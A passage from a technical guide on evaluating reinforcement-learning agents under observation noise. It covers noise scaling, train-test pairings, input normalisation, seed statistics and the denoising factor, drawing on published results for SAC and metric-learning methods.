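Suppose the tester changes the matrix after training. In the two-number example, the agent has learned to compute x₁ - x₂. Let the new rows be (1, 2) and (1, -1), so that x₁ = s + 2ξ and x₂ = s - ξ. The learned formula now gives 3ξ, which is pure noise. The state is still recoverable as (x₁ + 2x₂)/3, but the agent cannot detect that its old formula has stopped working.

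Training on many matrices would not solve the problem for an agent without memory. For a fresh Gaussian matrix with mean 0, the distribution of x = Az depends only on the length of z. A single observation therefore contains no information about the walker's posture beyond that length, which depends mostly on the noise when σ is high.

To succeed, an agent would have to work out the new mixture during the episode. This is possible in principle because independent noise has no pattern over time, while the walker's posture changes smoothly and responds to the motors. An agent with memory, trained on many matrices, might learn to look for combinations of inputs that it can predict and influence. The test would then measure rapid adaptation. A fixed policy should fail even if its encoder removed the training noise perfectly, so a low score is not evidence of poor filtering.

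### The comparison with encryption

Luo and colleagues say that information security inspired the projection, since encrypted data is private but can be recovered by decryption. They also write in a blog post about the study that the full-rank matrix enables "decryption". The comparison works for recoverability, because A acts as a key and anyone who has A⁻¹ can recover the state exactly.

The projection works less well for secrecy, because multiplying by a fixed matrix is a very weak cipher. Anyone with 56 linearly independent observations, each paired with its true state, could solve for the whole decoder B. The agent never sees such pairs, but it still gets clues about the state from its rewards and the regular motion of the body. The test depends on those clues, which good encryption would hide.

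The paper cites Craig Gentry's work on fully homomorphic encryption and Cynthia Dwork's work on differential privacy. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, which is loosely similar to an agent acting on x without reconstructing s. Differential privacy adds noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person. No key can remove that noise, so differential privacy is closer to sensor noise than to an invertible projection.

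## Choosing noise strength, noise dimension and the train-test pairing

The effect of a noise level σ depends on the scale of the readings. An error of 1 hardly matters for a reading that ranges over hundreds of units, but it overwhelms a sine or cosine, which stays between -1 and 1. Scale also matters for distractor noise, even though this noise leaves the readings intact, because the scale determines how much of the network's input is noise when training starts.

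### Scaling σ to the readings

One simple measure of strength is the total variance of the readings divided by the total variance of the noise. If each of n readings has variance 1 and each of m noise channels has variance σ², then

ratio = n / (mσ²)

For the walker, with 24 readings and 32 noise channels, the ratio is 18.75 at σ = 0.2, 0.75 at σ = 1 and 0.012 at σ = 8.

The walker's actual readings don't all have variance 1. Its fourteen orientation numbers are the sines and cosines of seven angles, and each sine-cosine pair has a total variance of at most 1, so the fourteen total at most 7. The nine velocities can vary far more. If each had a standard deviation of 5, their total variance would be 225, and the ratio at σ = 1 would be about 7 instead of 0.75. A tester should therefore measure the standard deviation of every reading in the clean task and report it next to σ, along with the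 policy that produced the readings, because a walker that takes random actions spends most of its time on the ground.

The scale of sensor noise has to be considered separately for each reading. The cart-pole task in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) has four readings, in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. A single σ of 0.1 would mean an error of 10 centimetres in the cart's position and about 6 degrees in the pole's angle, and there is no reason to expect these to be equally harmful. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) name the use of one noise level for all readings as a limitation of their experiments in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*.

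The tester can instead set the noise on each reading to a fixed fraction of that reading's standard deviation, say 10%. The drawback is that an essential reading that barely varies gets very little noise. For example, a well-balanced pole stays close to upright, so 10% of the standard deviation of its angle is a tiny error. A tester who wants to imitate a particular sensor should use the error listed on its data sheet, in physical units.

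It also matters whether a paper gives noise strength as a standard deviation or a variance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, defines the second parameter of its Gaussian noise as a variance but calls it a standard deviation when describing an experiment. Noise with a variance of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.32, so mistaking that 0.1 for a standard deviation would make the noise about three times too weak.

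### Two sweeps that share a setting

Luo and colleagues varied the noise on lists of readings in two sweeps. One used 32 channels with σ = 0.2, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the other used σ = 1 with 2, 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels. Both include the setting with 32 channels and σ = 1, so only nine of the ten settings are distinct. The total of 370 configurations includes this shared setting twice for each of 20 tasks, so only 350 are distinct.

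The table sorts the nine settings by total noise variance and gives the ratio for a body with 24 unit-variance readings.

| σ | m | Total noise variance | State variance / noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 1.28 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 32 | 128 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 32 | 512 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 32 | 2,048 | 0.012 |

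The noise variance grows 1,600-fold across the σ sweep but only 64-fold across the channel sweep, so a flatter curve in the channel sweep may reflect its narrower range. The design also omits every combination of many channels with strong noise, such as 128 channels at σ = 8, so it does not test whether the two compound each other.

Neither sweep includes a run without noise. On hopper/hop, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, SAC averages only 10 at σ = 0.2. Even this weak noise could be the cause, or SAC might be unable to learn the task in the time allowed even without noise. The simplest control keeps all 32 channels and sets σ to 0, which leaves the network's size unchanged.

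The highest noise level needs to be chosen as carefully as the lowest. Glossop and colleagues chose their levels so that most agents succeeded at the lowest and all failed at the highest. This avoids a sweep in which every method scores near the maximum or near zero. The highest level matters even more if the tester reduces a sweep to one number. Ou and colleagues, for example, use observation noise of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 and compute the area under the curve of success against noise. A controller that always succeeds up to 0.05 and always fails from 0.08 would score 65%. Adding a level at 0.20, where it also fails, would lower its score to about 33%.

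### More channels or stronger noise

Two of the nine settings have the same total noise variance, 128. One has 32 channels at σ = 2 and the other has 128 channels at σ = 1. If total variance determined the difficulty, agents would do equally well in both.

SAC does better with fewer, stronger noise channels than with more, weaker ones. Its average return over the 20 tasks, computed from the per-task results of Luo and colleagues, is 638 with 32 stronger channels and 568 with 128 weaker ones. At the shared setting of 32 channels and σ = 1, it is 653. Quadrupling σ from there lowers the return to 555. Quadrupling the number of channels instead lowers it almost as much, to 568, although the total noise variance rises by a factor of 4 rather than 16.

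The 95% confidence intervals for the two equal-variance settings overlap in every task except finger/spin, in which a robotic finger keeps an object spinning. But SAC's average is lower with 128 channels in 19 of the 20 tasks. If the two settings were equally hard, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 25,000 20-task comparisons.

Ordinary linear regression suggests one reason. Multiplying an irrelevant input by 2 halves its fitted coefficient and leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the number of irrelevant inputs matters. Each extra input adds a coefficient that can fit chance correlations in the training data. With 1,000 training examples and Gaussian inputs, fitting 56 coefficients raises the prediction error by about 6% above the minimum, and fitting 152 raises it by about 18%. σ still matters for SAC, because SAC does not solve a regression exactly and large inputs affect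 its gradients.

The effect also depends on the learning method. SimSR, which adds a behavioural metric and a self-prediction loss to SAC, averages 849 with 32 channels and 846 with 128. MICo, which learns a metric without self-prediction, drops from 635 to 530. More than a third of that drop comes from cartpole/swingup_sparse, where MICo's return falls from 787 to 0.6. In this task, the agent earns reward only once it has swung a pole upright.

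A signal-to-noise ratio alone therefore omits information that affects the result, so a paper should report σ and m separately. It should also report the number of readings n, since 32 noise channels are a larger share of the input for a cart-pole than for a quadruped.

### A grid of training noise and test noise

The tester must also choose the noise used in training and the noise used in testing. These choices form a grid, with training noise in the rows and test noise in the columns, and each cell measures something different. In the grid, σ₁ and σ₂ are two different nonzero noise levels.

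| | Test without noise | Test at σ₁ | Test at σ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Train without noise** | ability to learn the task | effect of unfamiliar noise on a finished policy | the same effect at another strength |
| **Train at σ₁** | lasting effect of training noise on the policy | ability to learn and act under this noise | tolerance of a change in noise strength |

Entries in the same row test one agent under different noise, while entries in the same column give agents trained with different noise the same test, so any difference within a column comes from training. Training and test noise match on the diagonal, so both change from one diagonal entry to the next.

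Luo and colleagues train a new agent at each noise level and test it at that same level, so their sweeps cover only matched training and test noise. On walker/stand, for example, SAC averages 959 at σ = 0.2 and 969 at σ = 8, but these scores come from separately trained agents.

With distractor noise, clean training makes the test score depend partly on the network's random initialization. The network needs inputs for the noise channels, so the tester would have to hold them at zero during training. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so weights on these channels get no updates from the loss and keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. Noise added at test time then passes through these weights into the rest of the network. Training at a small nonzero σ and testing at a larger one avoids this problem. Sensor noise doesn't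 cause it, because the agent has used every input in training.

### Clean training and a noisy test

Gu and colleagues call the pairing "In-training" when the disturbance is present in both training and testing, and "Post-training" when it is present only in testing. They applied both to HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot confined to a vertical plane, with Gaussian noise added to the observations. One of the algorithms they tested was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from the current policy's recent experience rather than from a large store of old records.

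*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the returns of PPO after clean training. HalfCheetah returns are not capped at 1000, so the relative losses are more informative.

| Noise in the test | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5751 | |
| observation, σ = 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| observation, σ = 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
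| action, σ = 0.10 | 3790 | 34% |
| action, σ = 0.15 | 3072 | 47% |

Most of the drop in return from observation noise has already occurred at σ = 0.10. Adding levels such as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 would show where the return starts to fall, which is more useful for choosing a sensor than a second level where the return is already near its lowest. The results also don't establish that agents are generally more sensitive to observation noise than to action noise because, as Wibowo and colleagues point out, equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances. An error of 0.1 in a joint angle is about 6 degrees, whereas an error of 0.1 in a motor command is 5% of its range from -1 to 1.

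Gu and colleagues found that performance fell especially quickly when training had not included the noise, so training with noise evidently helped for this robot at these noise levels.

A tester comparing several methods needs to check that "clean training" means the same thing for all of them. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of 17 robust learning algorithms tested under 273 perturbation settings, marks the algorithms that collect experience in a deliberately altered physical environment. It does not mark ATLA, which leaves the physics unchanged but trains the policy against an adversary that perturbs its observations. Unlike plain PPO, ATLA has therefore already trained on perturbed observations before an observation-noise test. A fair table would list ATLA separately or compare it with PPO trained under random noise.

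### When noise in training does the damage

On the cart-pole task, Glossop and colleagues got a very different result from the one on HalfCheetah. They trained PPO and a method that uses a population of adversaries, each at several levels of white noise, and tested every trained agent at several levels. Agents trained without noise coped fairly well with noisy observations, but any observation noise in training reduced the average return to nearly zero, whatever the noise in the test.

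The noise-trained agents failed even when tested with exact readings, so the problem was in what they had learned. The clean-trained agents balanced the pole with noisy readings, but a reader who saw only the grid's diagonal, where training and test noise match, might have concluded that such noise made balancing impossible.

Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agents could not learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time. To check whether the agents needed longer training, they extended it from one million steps to two million and found no improvement. But they report this check for noise in the dynamics (random pushes on the pole), so slow learning could still explain the collapse under observation noise.

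Bordne and Biedenkapp started from this result. They trained SAC for one million steps on walker/run, quadruped/run and humanoid/walk, adding Gaussian noise to every reading. Mild noise strongly impaired SAC on the quadruped and humanoid tasks. They say this confirms the earlier finding that noise during training is worse than the same noise during testing alone. The scores they cite come from agents trained at increasing noise levels, which shows that agents learn poorly under noise. Confirming the earlier finding would also require scores from agents trained without noise and tested at the same noise levels.

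They mainly studied plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data. To measure it during training, they gave a copy of the network a small extra task and recorded how much of the error it could remove in a fixed number of steps. On quadruped/run, noisier training produced more agents with low plasticity, and most runs that did no better than random behaviour had lost almost all of their plasticity. On walker/run, by contrast, noise left agents more plastic on average.

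Reinitializing the actor and critic every 200,000 steps improved returns on the two harder tasks. The relative advantage of resetting across the three tasks grew with the observation noise. Part of that growth may come from the scoring, which sets a random agent to 0 and the best configuration at each noise level to 1. When noise pushes all returns towards the random level, a small gap in raw return becomes a large gap in this score. On humanoid/walk at the highest noise level, σ = 0.05, all four variants of SAC reached about the same return.

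Plain SAC failed more severely on quadruped/run at σ = 0.05, where the critic's estimates of future reward diverged and training never recovered. A low return from such a run is almost no evidence about whether a quadruped can run with readings that noisy. Testers can recognize these runs by recording the critic's largest estimate during training, which adds little overhead.

The HalfCheetah and cart-pole results therefore conflict on whether training noise helps, and the studies differ in robot, noise scale and training procedure. A tester cannot assume that either result will hold for a new task, but can find out by training one agent with noise and one without, then testing both agents with and without noise.

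### Input normalisation

Many reinforcement-learning programs rescale each input before it reaches the network, by subtracting a running estimate of its mean and dividing by a running estimate of its standard deviation. Papers often don't mention this step, but it can change what a noise test measures.

In a distractor test, input normalisation with statistics learned during noisy training nearly cancels σ, as whitening does after a random projection. A sweep over five values of σ would then repeat almost the same test, whereas adding distractor channels would still make the test harder. Luo and colleagues list no input normalisation among their hyperparameters. Someone who repeats their sweep with a library that normalises by default could get a flat curve and mistakenly attribute it to the learning method.

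After clean training, the result also depends on whether the program freezes its statistics or keeps updating them during the test. For example, a test might add sensor noise with σ = 0.1 to a reading with a standard deviation of 0.05.

- **Frozen statistics.** The program still divides by 0.05. The true signal keeps its usual standard deviation of 1, but the noise on top of it has a standard deviation of 2, so the network receives many values outside the range it met in training.
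- **Fully updated statistics.** The noisy reading has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.11, and the program now divides by that. The input is back to its usual range, but the true signal has shrunk to 45% of its usual size, and the policy will tend to underreact to it.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the same in both cases, but the policy receives different inputs and can earn different returns. Updating the running mean can even hide a sensor fault such as a constant offset, because the mean gradually shifts to include it.

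How far the statistics move depends on the code. If the program averages over all steps since training began, ten test episodes of 1,000 steps add 1% to a million training steps, and the estimated standard deviation rises from 0.050 to 0.051. If it weights recent steps more heavily, or starts the test with fresh statistics, the statistics may adapt fully. In that case the score also depends on how many episodes the tester runs, because the agent's inputs change from the first episode to the last.

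Frozen statistics are especially risky for distractor channels that were zero during training. Their standard deviation is 0, and programs commonly add a small constant such as 10⁻⁸ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, the program divides by 10⁻⁴, which turns a noise value of 1 into an input of 10,000. Some programs clip inputs to between -10 and 10, so the channel jumps between the two extremes and the noise level hardly matters.

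Freezing the normalisation statistics at the end of training is the better default, since it keeps the whole agent fixed while the test noise changes. The tester should also report whether the noise is added before or after normalisation. Noise added afterwards is in units of each reading's standard deviation, so σ = 0.1 means 10% of that standard deviation, whether the reading is a joint angle or a velocity.

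## Running the sweep and reporting returns

A sweep trains a separate agent for every combination of task, noise setting, learning method and random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it determines the network's initial weights and the noise the agent receives. Two agents that differ only in their seed can get very different returns, so a tester who averages them carelessly can mistake the effect of the seed for robustness.

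### The protocol

Luo and colleagues ran 20 tasks in which the observations were lists of readings, with 12 seeds each, and 14 image tasks with five seeds each. With seven learning methods and nine distinct noise settings, the first group alone required 15,120 training runs. Some methods also take longer per run. In the noisy walker task, SimSR took 1.68 times as long as SAC per model update, and RAP took 2.08 times as long.

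Each run gets one score, the average of ten evaluations between 1.95 and 2.05 million training steps. Averaging reduces the effect of an unusually good or bad evaluation at the end of training. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), for example, the return of a typical deep Q-network run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 checkpoints, depending on the agent and task. Scoring only the final checkpoint made these agents' returns spread more widely across seeds.

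Each run's ten evaluations come from a single trained agent, so they count as one result. Treating 12 runs with ten evaluations each as 120 independent results would make the reported intervals about three times too narrow.

Some papers report the highest score a run reached at any point in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared this with end-of-training scores on Atari games and found that the choice between them could matter more than the choice of method. In a noise test, reporting the maximum favours unstable agents, because an agent whose return swings widely has more chances to reach a high value.

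Training length also needs a unit, either simulator steps or agent decisions, because the two differ when actions are repeated. Luo and colleagues repeat each action four times in most tasks, eight times in the two cart-pole swing-up tasks, and twice in finger/spin and the walker tasks. Two million simulator steps would be one million decisions in a walker task but 250,000 in a cart-pole swing-up task.

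### The seven agents

The seven agents differ in which losses they add to SAC to shape the encoder.

- SAC has no extra loss, so its encoder learns only from reward.
- DeepMDP also learns to predict the next reward and its own next representation.
- DBC (deep bisimulation control) makes both predictions and adds a metric loss, which pushes the distance between two representations to match the difference in their rewards and predicted futures.
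- DBC-normed is DBC with a limit on the size of the representation. It comes from Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, but without their exploration bonus.
- MICo learns its metric by comparing next observations drawn from the replay store, so it needs no predictions.
- RAP makes both predictions and corrects the reward part of its metric for the randomness of the agent's own actions.
- SimSR scales every representation to length 1, measures distance by the angle between representations, and predicts its next representation but not the reward.

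### Returns with noise beside the readings

The table gives each agent's average return over the 20 tasks at the weakest and strongest noise, with 32 noise channels. The averages come from the per-task results of Luo and colleagues.

| Agent | σ = 0.2 | σ = 8 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSR | 834 | 843 | none |
| DBC-normed | 658 | 642 | 2% |
| MICo | 618 | 552 | 11% |
| DeepMDP | 664 | 506 | 24% |
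| SAC | 683 | 502 | 27% |
| RAP | 572 | 469 | 18% |
| DBC | 429 | 304 | 29% |

SimSR's return barely changes when the standard deviation of the noise grows 40-fold. SAC ranks second at σ = 0.2 but fifth at σ = 8, so a study that tested only weak noise would have ranked it above DBC-normed and MICo.

SAC's decline is very uneven across tasks.

| Task | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
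| cartpole/balance | 969 | 965 | 962 | 969 | 968 |
| cartpole/balance_sparse | 816 | 920 | 973 | 996 | 985 |
| finger/spin | 951 | 898 | 851 | 681 | 226 |
| cartpole/swingup_sparse | 824 | 753 | 742 | 65 | 0 |
| all 20 tasks | 683 | 653 | 638 | 555 | 502 |

In cartpole/balance the pole starts near upright, and noise makes no measurable difference. In finger/spin the return falls at every step of the sweep. In cartpole/swingup_sparse, SAC performs fairly well up to σ = 2 and then fails almost completely. Finger/spin, cartpole/swingup_sparse and finger/turn_hard together account for 59% of SAC's total loss between σ = 0.2 and σ = 8.

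The return in cartpole/balance_sparse rises with the noise, but this probably doesn't mean that noise helps. The 95% interval at σ = 0.2 is ±183, wide enough that a few failed runs could explain the lower average there.

Swinging up a pole may be especially vulnerable to noise because its reward is sparse. The agent gets no signal about which inputs matter until it has half-solved the task, and strong noise makes that first success harder to learn from. A tester could check this conjecture by recording how many runs ever earn a reward.

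### Returns with random projection

With random projection, every agent's return drops significantly as σ rises from 0.2 to 8. DeepMDP and SimSR lose the least. Luo and colleagues present these results as curves rather than tables.

The projection curves and the main sweep's curves come from experiments that differ in more than the projection. The projection test covers six tasks: cartpole/balance, finger/turn_easy, finger/turn_hard, walker/run, quadruped/run and hopper/hop. Its agents also have LayerNorm, whereas *Understanding Metric Learning*, a poster on the study by Luo, Ni and colleagues, marks the 20-task sweep as run without it.

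The choice of tasks and the use of LayerNorm both change the baseline enough to matter. At σ = 8 without projection, SAC averages 502 over all 20 tasks but 435 over these six, which include a larger share of hard tasks. Adding LayerNorm raises the six-task average to 546. The effect of projection on SAC at σ = 8 is therefore the gap between its projected return and 546. Using 502 as the baseline would underestimate that effect by 44 points.

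At the other four noise levels, the published tables have no matching runs with LayerNorm but without projection. To measure the effect of projection across a whole sweep, a tester needs to rerun the test without projection, using the same tasks, network and seeds.

### Returns with noise behind the robot

The next table gives averages over 14 image tasks for four of the six backgrounds. The other two backgrounds are static images, one grey and one in colour.

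| Agent | Clean | Grey video | Colour video | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| all seven | 680 | 595 | 552 | 512 |

Gaussian noise is the hardest background on average. Luo and colleagues call this surprising, since each pixel is independent and the noise contains no shapes that an encoder could mistake for a limb. DBC is an exception, doing much worse with either kind of video than with noise.

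Five of the seven agents lose only about 4% of their return on average when a grey video background replaces a clean one, but DBC loses 44% and DBC-normed loses 31%.

Even for SAC, the drop from 675 to 654 is small because of one task, point_mass/easy. SAC's return there is 327 with a clean background and 884 with grey video, and the clean figure has an interval of ±556. Without this task, SAC's average falls from 702 with a clean background to 636 with grey video. In reacher/easy, where an arm must touch a target, its return falls from 606 to 314.

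Tuning may also contribute to the result. Luo and colleagues took most settings, such as learning rates, from each method's original code, and they say these settings are well tuned for clean and grey backgrounds. An agent tuned on Gaussian noise might do better on it.

On Atari games, the order of difficulty was reversed. In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) replaced the black parts of the screen with Gaussian noise or videos of driving cars. Luo and colleagues note that the games were harder with video than with Gaussian noise, and suggest that the difference between Atari and the DeepMind Control suite might explain the reversal.

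The variety of the videos could also matter. In the study by Luo and colleagues, each parallel training environment loops through 1000 frames from four or five clips, whereas the Atari experiments drew on 840 videos. An agent may learn to ignore a few familiar clips more easily than hundreds of different ones. Training on the Control suite with 10, 100 and 800 clips would test this.

The Atari paper also tested image versions of four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. It left them out of its proposed benchmark because the trained policies turned out to be open-loop, meaning that their actions did not depend on the observation at all. Tests of walking or running robots can have this problem because a robot can get some distance by repeating a fixed rhythm of motor commands.

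A policy that ignores its observations has a perfectly flat curve in a noise sweep, even though it has not learned to filter noise. A tester can detect this by feeding the trained agent observations recorded in another episode. If the return stays the same, the agent is not using what it observes, and its score does not measure observation robustness.

### Mean or interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for combining tasks. It pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. This prevents one game from dominating on Atari, where scores are scaled so that an average human gets 1 but have no upper limit. Two methods scored above 50 on the game James Bond.

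Returns in the DeepMind Control suite cannot exceed 1000, so a single task can shift a 20-task mean by at most 50 points. Luo and colleagues use the ordinary mean because the interquartile mean would ignore tasks that are very easy or very hard.

The 20 task averages can illustrate the effect of trimming, although the full method needs the individual runs. Without the five lowest and five highest averages, SAC's mean return is 783 at σ = 0.2 and 524 at σ = 8, a loss of 33%, compared with 27% without trimming. The two trimmed means cover different sets of tasks, because cartpole/swingup_sparse is in the middle ten at σ = 0.2 but is discarded at σ = 8, where its return is 0. SimSR's trimmed mean is 900 at both levels because trimming removes acrobot/swingup and hopper/hop, where it scores below 300.

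For a noise sweep with capped returns, the ordinary mean is a better headline figure than a trimmed mean. Trimming discards some of the complete failures, which are among the most important results such a test can find.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the interquartile mean within a task instead. With nine seeds, it drops the two best and two worst runs and averages the middle five. This reduces the influence of outliers, but it can also remove a rare success. SAC's average of 65 on cartpole/swingup_sparse at σ = 4 appears to come from one agent that scored about 782 and eleven that scored 0. The interquartile mean of those 12 runs is 0, which hides the run that solved the task.

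Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each possible score. Even a crude version based on task averages shows that strong noise makes SAC fail on more tasks but barely affects its best results. SAC scores above 900 on five of the 20 tasks at both σ = 0.2 and σ = 8, but the number of tasks on which it scores below 100 rises from two to five.

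### Intervals over seeds and over tasks

A confidence interval on the returns depends on what would change if the sweep were repeated. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, gives the rule that the unit of resampling should follow the unit of variation. Under this rule, the tester should resample seeds to estimate how returns would vary with new seeds on the same tasks, and resample tasks to estimate how they would vary on new tasks.

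Luo and colleagues report 95% intervals across tasks for their aggregated results. SAC's mean, calculated from the task averages, is 683 ± 144 at σ = 0.2 and 502 ± 181 at σ = 8. These intervals overlap heavily, so a reader might conclude that noise had no clear effect.

Most of that width comes from differences between tasks, since SAC scores 974 on one and 10 on another at the same noise level. A paired comparison removes this variation by calculating the loss within each task before averaging. The average loss is 182 points before rounding, with an interval from 58 to 305, which is clearly above zero.

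If the 20 tasks stay fixed and only the seeds vary, the intervals shrink to about ±22 and ±20, and the loss is between about 152 and 211 points. This range for the loss indicates whether repeating the same sweep would give a similar result. The range from 58 to 305 is more relevant to someone with a different robot, but it is only a rough guide because the tasks are not a random sample. Four of the 20 use a cart-pole, three use the walker, and three use the finger.

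Agarwal and colleagues propose a stratified bootstrap for computing intervals over seeds. The tester draws runs at random with replacement from each task's results, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated averages is the interval. In their tests on Atari, the method worked well with as few as ten runs per task but gave intervals that were too narrow with three.

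The per-task intervals of Luo and colleagues instead match Student's t formula, which assumes that the average over runs follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution. For cartpole/swingup_sparse at σ = 4, SAC's result is 65 ± 143.5, so the interval's lower end is -78, an impossible return. One run at 782 and eleven at 0 produce this average and interval. A bootstrap on the same 12 runs gives an interval from 0 to about 196. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends using the bootstrap by default and the t formula when the data meet its assumptions.

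Readers can use the same arithmetic to check how many runs a result is based on. Five returns between 0 and 1,000 cannot give a t interval wider than ±680. The published result for DeepMDP on the image version of cartpole/swingup_sparse with Gaussian noise is 250 ± 1,074, which is consistent with three runs, one scoring about 749 and the others close to 0. Two more image results also exceed ±680, so some averages evidently rest on fewer than the stated five seeds.

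Five seeds are few, and for the same spread between runs they give a t interval about twice as wide as 12 seeds would. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports intervals whose half-width averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the easiest tasks but still 30% on the hardest, so a tester with a limited budget gains most by adding seeds to hard tasks.

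Large tables also tend to contain false positives. Seven agents form 21 pairs, which makes 420 comparisons over 20 tasks at each noise level. Even if all the agents were equally good, about 21 of these comparisons would pass a 5% significance test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests corrections such as Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

These problems have affected published rankings on the same suite, DeepMind Control. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined nine methods on six of its image tasks. After accounting for uncertainty, they found that most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to improve on.

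### Points lost, share lost and task difficulty

Between σ = 0.2 and σ = 8, SAC's return falls by about 180 points, or 27%, and DBC's falls by about 125 points, or 29%. DBC is more robust in points lost, but not in percentage lost. Its return has less room to fall because it already fails at many tasks under weak noise.

Relative loss can also mislead when the starting return is low. SAC's return on hopper/hop falls from 10.1 to 0.1, a loss of 99% but only ten points out of a possible 1000. An average of relative losses would give this drop the same weight as the collapse on cartpole/swingup_sparse. Any percentage should therefore appear beside the starting return, ideally from a run without noise.

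Some tasks barely separate the agents. Luo and colleagues averaged each agent's return over all the noise settings and divided the best agent's average by the worst's. The ratio is 1.2 for ball_in_cup/catch and cartpole/swingup, and 162 for hopper/hop. A sweep of only tasks like the first two would make the choice of method seem almost irrelevant.

The ratio exaggerates how informative hopper/hop is, though. The best and worst averages on that task are 243 and 1.5, a gap of 242 points. On hopper/stand the ratio is only 39, but the averages are 878 and 22, a gap of 856. Because a mean over tasks adds up points, the larger gap gives hopper/stand far more influence on the ranking. A tester who can run only a few tasks should look at the gap as well as the ratio and avoid tasks on which every agent fails.

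A single task can decide which method has the higher average return. With Gaussian noise behind the robot, RAP averages 618 over the 14 image tasks and SimSR averages 564. RAP's lead comes from reacher/easy, where it scores 962 and SimSR scores 83. Without that task, SimSR is slightly ahead, with 601 against 591.

Difficulty ratings also depend on which agents the tester includes. Luo and colleagues rate finger/turn_hard as hard because the seven agents average 436 on it, yet SimSR averages 893.

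### What a results table must state

- The number of readings n, the number of noise channels m, the noise level σ, any projection, and whether testing used the same noise as training.
- The number of independent training runs behind each result, including any that crashed or are missing.
- The length of training, in simulator steps or agent decisions, and the checkpoints that each score averages.
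- Any difference between rows other than the noise, such as normalisation layers or the set of tasks.
- The return without noise, or at the lowest level tested, beside every loss.
- The statistic that combines the runs, and whether its interval covers new seeds or new tasks.
- The return for every task, with the individual runs in a file that readers can download.

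## Measuring what the encoder filters out: the denoising factor

The return depends on the whole agent. When it falls, noise may be reaching the representation, or the actor and critic may have learned badly from a noise-free representation. To examine the encoder by itself, Luo and colleagues introduced the denoising factor (DF), which compares the distance an encoder puts between different states with the distance it puts between noisy versions of the same state. Earlier papers had recommended behavioural metrics for their ability to filter noise, but had mostly judged this by returns.

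The denoising factor (DF) uses only distances between the encoder's representations. A tester can't simply compare those representations with the true state, because the agent doesn't receive the true state as input and can store the same information in any order, scale or combination across its 50 internal numbers.

### Two average distances

The calculation starts from an observation x that the agent meets during evaluation, called the anchor. Suppose it shows the walker in mid-stride. A positive example x₊ has the same posture with freshly drawn noise. A negative example x₋ is an observation drawn at random from everything the agent meets. If φ is the encoder, the two scores and the DF are:

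- **Positive score (Pos):** the mean distance between φ(x) and φ(x₊)
- **Negative score (Neg):** the mean distance between φ(x) and φ(x₋)

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

The scheme comes from the triplet loss used in face recognition, which pulls two photographs of one person together and pushes photographs of different people apart.

The oracle encoder gives x and x₊ the same representation, so Pos is 0 and DF is 1. An encoder that outputs only noise puts all pairs equally far apart on average, so it has a DF of 0. Values in between are easier to interpret as the ratio Pos/Neg = (1 − DF)/(1 + DF). At a DF of 0.5, redrawing the noise moves the representation a third as far as switching to a random observation does. This fraction falls to a ninth at a DF of 0.8 and a nineteenth at 0.9.

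Luo and colleagues give the range of DF as -1 to 1, but with independent Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance the exact score cannot be negative. Observations in a positive pair differ only in their noise, while those in a negative pair usually differ in posture too. For any two probability distributions, the mean Euclidean distance between draws from different distributions is at least the average of the mean distances within each, so Neg is never smaller than Pos. The worst possible exact score is therefore 0, and a slightly negative estimate comes from sampling error.

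DF is also a partial check on a learned behavioural metric. Computing the exact metric is nearly impossible when observations have many dimensions, so a tester usually has nothing to compare the learned distances with. Positive pairs are an exception for the bisimulation metric, the original behavioural metric, which compares rewards and next states under every action. Luo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two observations in a positive pair is exactly 0 under this metric, because any action earns the same reward from both and their possible next states can be matched so that each matched pair again differs only in noise. The correct distance for negative pairs remains unknown, so DF does not test whether the encoder spaces different postures correctly.

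### The procedure

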